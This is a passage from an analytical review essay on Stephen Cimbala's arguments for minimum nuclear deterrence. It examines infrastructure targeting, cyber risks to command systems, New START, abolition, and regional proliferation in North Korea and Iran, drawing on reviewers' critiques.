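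Cimbala suggests aiming instead at what he calls information and infrastructure. The targets would include electricity, transport, refineries, depots, military industry and parts of the enemy's warning and command systems. The purpose would be to paralyse the state and its armed forces rather than to kill as many people as possible. He accepts that many civilians would die anyway, and adds in a note that even small nuclear attacks on infrastructure would do unprecedented damage.

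Cimbala considers three objections, one of which is that a government afraid of losing its networks might attack first. He calls this concern "not unreasonable" but offers no real answer to it.

Another objection is that the threat might not be frightening enough. Cimbala replies that leaders have never needed the prospect of total destruction to be cautious. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy's advisers badly wanted to avoid war even though the United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. This seems right, especially since losing the national power grid to nuclear weapons would not feel like a limited punishment.

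The last objection is that nobody knows how to end a war of this kind. The victim might not know who had launched a cyberattack, nuclear explosions might cut the power lines and cables that negotiators needed, and third parties might exploit the confusion. Cimbala responds by including conventional weapons in the retaliation, which gives leaders a less destructive option but does not restore power or communications. His target list makes the problem worse because it includes command systems. Later in the article he warns that leaders cannot control or end a war when their opponent is "brain dead".

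### Conventional strike and Russian fears

The conventional weapons Cimbala has in mind are prompt global strike systems, which could hit distant targets quickly and precisely. He suggests they could carry devices to disable electronics, for example with microwaves or an electromagnetic pulse. The United States could also use them preemptively against terrorists' weapons bunkers.

Russia strongly dislikes the idea. According to Cimbala, its military studied the American air campaign against Iraq in 1991 and concluded that similar attacks could threaten Russia. NATO was expanding toward Russia's borders at the same time, and Russia's conventional forces had become much weaker than the alliance's. In his 2014 article, Cimbala reports a claim by Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin that 3,000 to 4,000 precision weapons destroyed 80–90% of Russia's nuclear potential in Pentagon computer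 games. Rogozin had an obvious interest in making the threat sound serious, but his claim shows what Russian officials said they feared.

If the United States put a conventional warhead on a missile that normally carries a nuclear one, Russian radar operators could not tell which warhead was coming. Cimbala proposes using separate launchers for the two missions and letting Russia verify the separation.

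This would help Russia tell conventional missiles from nuclear ones, provided that inspectors could visit the launchers and Russia believed that nobody had switched the warheads since. It would not address Rogozin's complaint, because a conventional missile that can destroy a silo threatens Russia's deterrent however clearly the United States labels it. That threat grows as the number of silos falls, and Cimbala's plan would reduce Russia's nuclear force while improving the American weapons that Russia fears could destroy it. In 2014 he noted that China might have the same worry about its own, smaller force.

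### Should the number come first?

In his review of *Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age*, Crawford criticises the book's case for minimum deterrence as "an exercise in mathematical possibilities defined by varying states of alert readiness". He says Cimbala acknowledges that national strategy is important but doesn't explain how the strategy would work or how many weapons it would take to threaten an adversary's targets. Crawford therefore thinks the book doesn't answer the main question, "How much is enough?"

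The criticism is fair when applied to the calculations, which show how many warheads would survive but not how many a state needs. The infrastructure proposal partly answers it by giving the warheads a purpose, but Cimbala does not list the targets or estimate how many warheads each would require.

Keith Payne made a broader version of the argument to a Senate subcommittee in July 2012, in response to a report by the disarmament group Global Zero, not to Cimbala. Payne (2012) holds that governments should work out what would deter each opponent and then choose their forces, and that supporters of minimum deterrence instead choose a low number of weapons and redefine the targets to fit it. His example is Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, who judged American forces by whether they could kill 20–25% of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. One of McNamara's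 officials later wrote that this standard was mainly meant to justify refusing requests for more weapons.

Payne also argues that the United States needs a large and varied force because nobody knows which threats will matter to future opponents. The United States has also promised to protect some thirty allies, who may want more reassurance than a minimum force provides. In his testimony, Payne objected to Global Zero's proposal to eliminate land-based missiles because he thought it would let an attacker destroy most of the force with a handful of weapons. That objection does not apply to Cimbala, whose main calculations keep land-based missiles, submarines and bombers.

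Payne is right that Cimbala starts from a few hundred surviving warheads and then asks what they could usefully hit. But Payne's point about uncertainty applies to large arsenals too. If nobody can know that 500 weapons will be enough, the same is true of 1,550, so his argument sets no clear upper limit on the size of an arsenal. In *War Games*, Cimbala (2017) lists Payne's concerns about flexibility and allies among the main objections to minimum deterrence, along with the possibility that even a modest advance in missile defence could neutralise a small force.

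### After New START

Cimbala expected New START to be a step toward lower limits, but no further cuts followed. In 2017 he urged the United States and Russia to extend it, and in 2021 they did so for five years. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after on-site inspections had stopped, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Without the treaty's limits, the United States could add warheads to its existing missiles fairly easily. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) estimates that its submarine missiles could go from about 960 warheads to 1,626 and its land-based missiles from about 400 to 1,000, for a total of 2,626 before counting any bombers. The estimate describes what is possible rather than what Washington has decided, but its total is far above the ceiling Cimbala started from.

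China is a bigger obstacle than it was in 2012. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in mid-2024 and expected it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. Cimbala and Korb now propose a limit of 1,000 deployed weapons each for the United States, Russia and China, and 500 for the other nuclear states combined. The limit would not constrain China for some years, while the United States and Russia would have to make large cuts. Cimbala and Korb admit that China might refuse to take part, but hope it will come to value the status of a negotiating partner and the chance to avoid an arms race.

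Cimbala and Korb also discuss the fear that Russia and China could combine their forces, which would give them 2,000 weapons against the United States' 1,000. They find it hard to imagine either country following the other into a nuclear war. This does not fully answer the concern, because American planners could also worry that a war with one country would leave the United States with too few weapons to deter the other.

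Missile defence has also become more ambitious. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on a nationwide shield, later named Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in space and defend against major powers as well as smaller ones. The previous summer, Cimbala and Lowther, in *Strategic Missile Defense and Nuclear Arms Control*, had judged that neither the United States nor Russia was likely, within a decade, to be able to stop most of the other's retaliation. They point out that an attacker needs only a few warheads to get through, while the defender has to stop nearly all of them. They still think defences are worth having, since even limited ones could stop a small attack and make a large one harder to plan. But they warn that space-based defences able to disable an opponent's warning satellites could become part of a first strike.

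Cimbala and Lowther also acknowledge the limits of calculations like those in the 2012 article. They write that "all models of nuclear warfare are subjective, regardless of their pretensions to objectivity", and that adding defences makes the results even less certain.

It is not entirely clear how committed Cimbala remains to equal, minimal forces. In *Nuclear Modernization and the Sentinel ICBM*, he and Lowther argue that the United States "must exceed" its adversaries' nuclear capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with giving all three powers the same ceiling. They may mean better weapons rather than more of them. Cimbala had argued in *War Games* that a smaller force with improved weapons might deter just as well as a larger one. But Russia and China would probably see better American weapons as a reason to keep more of their own.

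## Abolition, proliferation and the order the book recommends

Cimbala's proposed cuts are the first step in a larger political programme. In Diskaya's summary, the best the world can hope for is a global regime of minimum deterrence led by the United States and Russia. Once the two countries had reduced their arsenals, they could firmly oppose new nuclear states. They would also ensure that "rogue" states that already had nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, dismantled them under international control.

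Every step needs cooperation from more than one government. Moscow and Washington have to trust each other enough to sign a treaty and let inspectors verify compliance. Other governments have to accept a ban that Moscow and Washington, which lead the nonproliferation regime, do not apply to themselves. North Korea's neighbours, above all China, have to keep up the pressure on it, and its rulers have to believe they would be safer without the bomb.

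American and Russian cuts could discourage other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the recognised nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Cuts would answer the complaint that the nuclear powers have broken their promise. Negotiating the cuts might also get Washington and Moscow used to voting together in the UN Security Council, where either can veto sanctions.

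The votes probably matter more than the example, because the fears that make a state want the bomb do not go away when the United States cuts its arsenal from 1,550 warheads to 1,000.

The programme also demands disarmament only from the rogues. Cimbala defends this kind of distinction between nuclear states in *War Games*, where he says that who owns the weapons matters as much as how many owners there are, and that almost nobody worries about the British or French arsenals because both countries are democracies content with the existing order. This is a reasonable guide to which arsenals are dangerous, but a much weaker argument to put to a government being told to give up its own.

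### The case against abolition

Diskaya reports that Cimbala considers a world without nuclear weapons improbable and impractical, because nobody could guarantee that no rogue state or terrorist group was secretly building a bomb. According to Crawford, Cimbala contrasts the dream of such a world with seven or eight awkward facts on pages 118–19, including Israel's undeclared arsenal and non-state groups' pursuit of nuclear materials.

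Secret rebuilding by a state is the more serious problem. A government that hid ten bombs from a rival with 1,000 would gain very little, but in a disarmed world the same ten bombs would give it a temporary monopoly. Every government would know this and have a reason to keep its weapons engineers in practice. The terrorist half of the argument is weaker, because an arsenal of 1,000 American warheads doesn't frighten terrorists and abolition would, if anything, leave them less to steal.

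A Carnegie Endowment article (2014) reverses the comparison between abolition and minimum deterrence. It argues that minimum deterrence would be neither stable nor permanent, because states would become uneasy whenever intelligence, missile defence or conventional strike weapons improved, and might respond by building more warheads. After abolition, the same improvements would help, because better intelligence would catch cheats and missile defences too weak to stop a large attack might still stop a handful of hidden missiles.

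This does not settle the matter, since a cheat could deliver a bomb by ship or truck. But the criticism of minimum deterrence is good, because Cimbala's own calculations show how much missile defences or a cyberattack could reduce a small force's retaliation.

Diskaya argues in reply to the book that the role and appeal of nuclear weapons can change over time. By 2017 Cimbala partly agreed, writing in *War Games* that "feasibility is fungible". He noted that an American military superpower had seemed inconceivable before the Second World War and that many experts had denied an atomic bomb could ever be built. He thought it might take a catastrophic accident or a deliberate nuclear attack to make abolition more feasible. In *Getting Nuclear Weapons Right*, Cimbala compared the problem to the "tragedy of the commons", in which each power refuses to sacrifice its own advantage for the common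 good. A change in attitudes could lead governments to give up all their nuclear weapons, but it would have to last, because they could still gain an advantage by cheating after they disarmed.

### World government

Some scholars think that only a world nuclear government, controlling all nuclear weapons and materials, could permanently remove the danger of nuclear war. Diskaya complains that Cimbala gives this idea a single paragraph. Cimbala concludes that it is even less realistic than abolition because no state would ever give up its sovereignty. Diskaya replies that recent work describes a small federal authority rather than an all-powerful world state.

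The book's one paragraph on abolition is too little, especially as Cimbala's own alternatives need some of the same international oversight. He wrote in 2017 that abolition would almost certainly require an international authority able to carry out intrusive inspections. Dismantling North Korea's weapons under international control would require a similar authority, at least in one country.

Even a small authority that left taxes, schools and most laws alone would have to take nuclear weapons away from the United States, Russia and China, and those weapons are the part of their sovereignty they guard most closely. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms, which would have let the Americans keep their bombs until the controls were working. A modern authority would face the same argument about who disarms first. It would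 also have to deal with any state that refused to obey, and Diskaya does not say how.

### Why rely on deterrence at all?

Diskaya's main objection is that Cimbala argues throughout the book that cyberwar makes nuclear war more likely in a serious crisis, but then asks readers to rely on nuclear deterrence. Diskaya calls this "a rather surprising conclusion" and adds that the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war several times, notably in 1962 and 1983, even though each expected retaliation.

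Cimbala argues that minimum deterrence is the most realistic alternative to an unregulated nuclear world. This is a fair reply to someone who wants abolition soon, because the dangers of deterrence don't prove that a safer option is available. But it doesn't explain why smaller arsenals would reduce the danger of cyberattack. A hacked radar can show a false attack whether its owner has 1,550 warheads or 1,000, and Cimbala later accepted that small forces may be more vulnerable to cyberattack.

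Changing how states operate their weapons would do more to answer the objection. Governments could keep missiles off high alert, plan to ride out an attack, and stay out of each other's command networks. Cimbala and Korb included the first of these measures in their 2024 version of minimum deterrence. Without them, the cuts might make a nuclear war somewhat less destructive, but they would not make one less likely.

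Cimbala himself raises several doubts about deterrence in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century* (2017). He objects that rational deterrence theory deals with the rationality of means but not of ends, because it leaves out the question of whether fighting a nuclear war to save a society could ever make sense. He also draws on the political scientist Scott Sagan, who found that military organisations prefer to strike first once war seems inevitable. Between nuclear states, preparing to strike first could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent.

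He also returns to the summer of 1914, when the great powers should have been deterred because military technology favoured defenders and a long war would exhaust everyone's money and men. Instead, their leaders convinced themselves that quick offensives would produce a short war. Cimbala thinks the Cold War is mixed evidence for deterrence, because the superpowers had other reasons not to fight, including memories of the Second World War and their ability to get most of what they wanted without another one.

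Cimbala's position is coherent despite these doubts, because he worries mainly about a world with several regional nuclear rivalries. In *War Games* he credits Russia and NATO with considerable experience of managing nuclear risks, and says that new nuclear powers face a steep learning curve. He would therefore keep deterrence between the United States and Russia, which have practised it longest, and try to stop it spreading. The weakness of this position is that their experience includes the nuclear scares of 1962 and 1983, when they may have avoided war by luck.

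### Geography and small nuclear states

The book's third chapter is called "Geography and Nuclear Arms Control". Cimbala used the same title for the first chapter of *The New Nuclear Disorder* (2016), which is probably the best guide to his thinking, although the texts may differ. He argues there that distance and terrain still matter to strategy despite long-range missiles. The United States and Russia are large enough to scatter their missiles and bomber bases widely, as the Soviet Union did to make a disarming attack harder. Access to the ocean helps even more. American missile submarines were virtually undetectable at sea during the Cold War, though vulnerable in port.

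Geography also matters in cyberwar because hackers need somewhere safe to work, and a government that finds them could in principle attack the building. Cimbala rules this out when the hackers are in a powerful state such as China or Russia, where the victim would have to retaliate through the network instead.

This makes small arsenals safer for large countries than for small ones. A small state without missile submarines has few places to hide its weapons, so its leaders have more reason to fire early. Cimbala wrote in *War Games* that a lack of "strategic depth", the room to absorb an attack, will matter more if more small states acquire nuclear weapons. But he also noted that nuclear weapons help Pakistan deter the larger and conventionally stronger India. His argument about geography supports his fear of proliferation better than it supports his remedy, because American and Russian cuts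 would not give Pakistan more strategic depth.

### Nuclear first use in Europe

In chapter seven, Cimbala asks whether nuclear first use is a "risky bargain" for European peace. During the Cold War, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if a Soviet conventional attack was succeeding. This policy relied partly on tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use in or near the fighting. Cimbala's fullest later discussion is in *War Games*, where he says that these weapons symbolised the American commitment to Europe and gave the European allies a part in nuclear policy. But the allies would presumably have had to agree unanimously to use them, possibly while losing a war, and a series of ambiguous incidents could have hidden the point at which a conventional war was turning nuclear.

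In *Getting Nuclear Weapons Right*, Cimbala sets out two arguments for keeping tactical weapons. The first is that they deter because neither side could be sure of controlling what followed their use. The second is that a small strike could show resolve while remaining clearly separate from a larger nuclear campaign. He finds both plausible in the abstract, but they conflict, because the first works only if escalation is hard to control and the second only if it is easy.

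By 2017 Cimbala could not see how NATO's tactical nuclear weapons helped against Russian deception and covert action, and he found it hard to imagine the alliance's 28 members (now 32) promptly agreeing to use them. He called Russia's idea of using a few nuclear weapons to "de-escalate" a war "grotesquely inappropriate", but thought leaders would in practice find a political settlement first.

Russia has since repeatedly and explicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons in connection with its war against Ukraine. Kamp (2025), in a policy brief for the German Council on Foreign Relations, points out that NATO has no agreed nuclear strategy of its own. The alliance announced the end of its standing peacetime nuclear plans in 1999 and has largely forgotten them. The book's ceilings would not help much here because they cover only deployed long-range weapons. Russia has far more tactical nuclear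 weapons than NATO, and it could keep them all.

### Cooperation with Russia after Crimea

The book's assumption that Washington and Moscow would lead together has fared worse than its others. Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, and Cimbala ended *The New Nuclear Disorder* with a chapter on the events of those weeks. He still supported the programme, and in *War Games* he argued against the "conventional wisdom" that arms control with Russia had become impossible, unnecessary or misguided. "If Washington and Moscow do not lead, nothing good will happen," he wrote. He expected more states to acquire nuclear weapons, some existing arsenals to grow, and the risks of nuclear terrorism and nuclear war to increase.

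His evidence was that the United States and Russia still cooperated when it suited them. Russia supported the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. The two air forces coordinated to avoid each other over Syria while backing opposite sides, and in February 2016 Obama and Putin arranged a temporary halt to the fighting there.

Cimbala was right that a bad relationship is no reason to give up on arms control, since friendly countries hardly need it. But his examples show less cooperation than his programme requires. None of them obliged Russia or the United States to give up a single weapon, and avoiding mid-air collisions is much less demanding than jointly policing the world's nuclear order.

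Arms control between the United States and Russia then deteriorated further. In *The INF Treaty and New START*, Cimbala (2019) described the fate of the 1987 treaty banning American and Russian intermediate-range missiles as uncertain, and the treaty collapsed that August. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the two countries lost New START as well. Cimbala and Lowther, in *The Evolving Context for Deterrence*, call Russia's aggression and nuclear threats an unprecedented challenge for NATO. That description is hard to reconcile with the book's plan for Russia to co-lead the regime.

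### North Korea and Iran

The book includes a chapter on North Korea, covering "dangers and options". Cimbala later suggested, in *Getting Nuclear Weapons Right*, that the United States, China, Russia, South Korea and Japan should engage with North Korea together, while warning it clearly about the consequences of starting a war. He also included a 2017 US Army War College exercise on how to rebuild North Korea's government, economy and legal system after a hypothetical war.

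North Korea had tested two nuclear devices when the book appeared, and tested four more by the end of 2017. Russia then went from pressuring North Korea to protecting it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions, and three months later the two countries signed a mutual defence treaty. North Korean troops later fought for Russia against Ukraine. The essay collection *Navigating the New Nuclear Map* identifies a risk of coordinated nuclear coercion by Russia, China and North Korea. The third step of Cimbala's programme needed two of those governments to work against the other.

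Some analysts have given up on disarming North Korea. In *The New Nuclear Age* (2025), Ankit Panda recommends that Washington drop this goal and accept North Korea as a nuclear state able to harm the United States. The political scientist Mark Bell, reviewing the book, objects that Panda describes governments competing hard for nuclear advantage and then recommends restraint, which such governments are unlikely to want. Diskaya found a similar problem in Cimbala's book.

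Iran was at first a better case for Cimbala. The 2015 agreement came a year after Crimea and had the support of Russia, the European Union and the Security Council, which is close to the joint leadership he wanted. Cimbala thought it had presumably capped the Iranian programme "at least temporarily". He had warned that an Iranian bomb could lead Saudi Arabia and Turkey to want their own. But Cimbala's approach relied on Washington being a steady partner too, and the United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran then exceeded the agreement's limits, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

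### How readers received the book

Crawford recommended the book to lay readers and graduate students. He thought it explained the subject clearly without talking down to them, but found its constant lists distracting. He also noted that Cimbala wrote it before Russia moved into Crimea, an event Crawford misdated to March 2013. Diskaya called the account of nuclear dangers "insightful, systematic and comprehensive". He thought its main failing was the thin discussion of alternatives to a nuclear-armed world, though he saw some value in Cimbala's pessimism as a reminder of the constraints on anyone trying to change that world.

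The warmest praise for *Nuclear Weapons in the Information Age* comes from the publisher's endorsements. Lawrence Korb of the Center for American Progress called it "a must read for analysts and policymakers". John Allen Williams, a political scientist at Loyola University Chicago, wrote that nobody since Bernard Brodie and Henry Kissinger had done more to advance understanding of nuclear weapons issues. Publishers print endorsements to sell books, and Korb later became Cimbala's co-author, so these comments are weak evidence of the book's wider reputation.

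Other scholars have taken up the book's warning about cyberattacks more than its political programme. In the 2016 draft of *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay quote the "preemption button" sentence, although they may have taken it from one of Cimbala's articles. They think a government that discovered holes in its warning system might instead conclude that the balance of power was worse than it had believed, and compromise.
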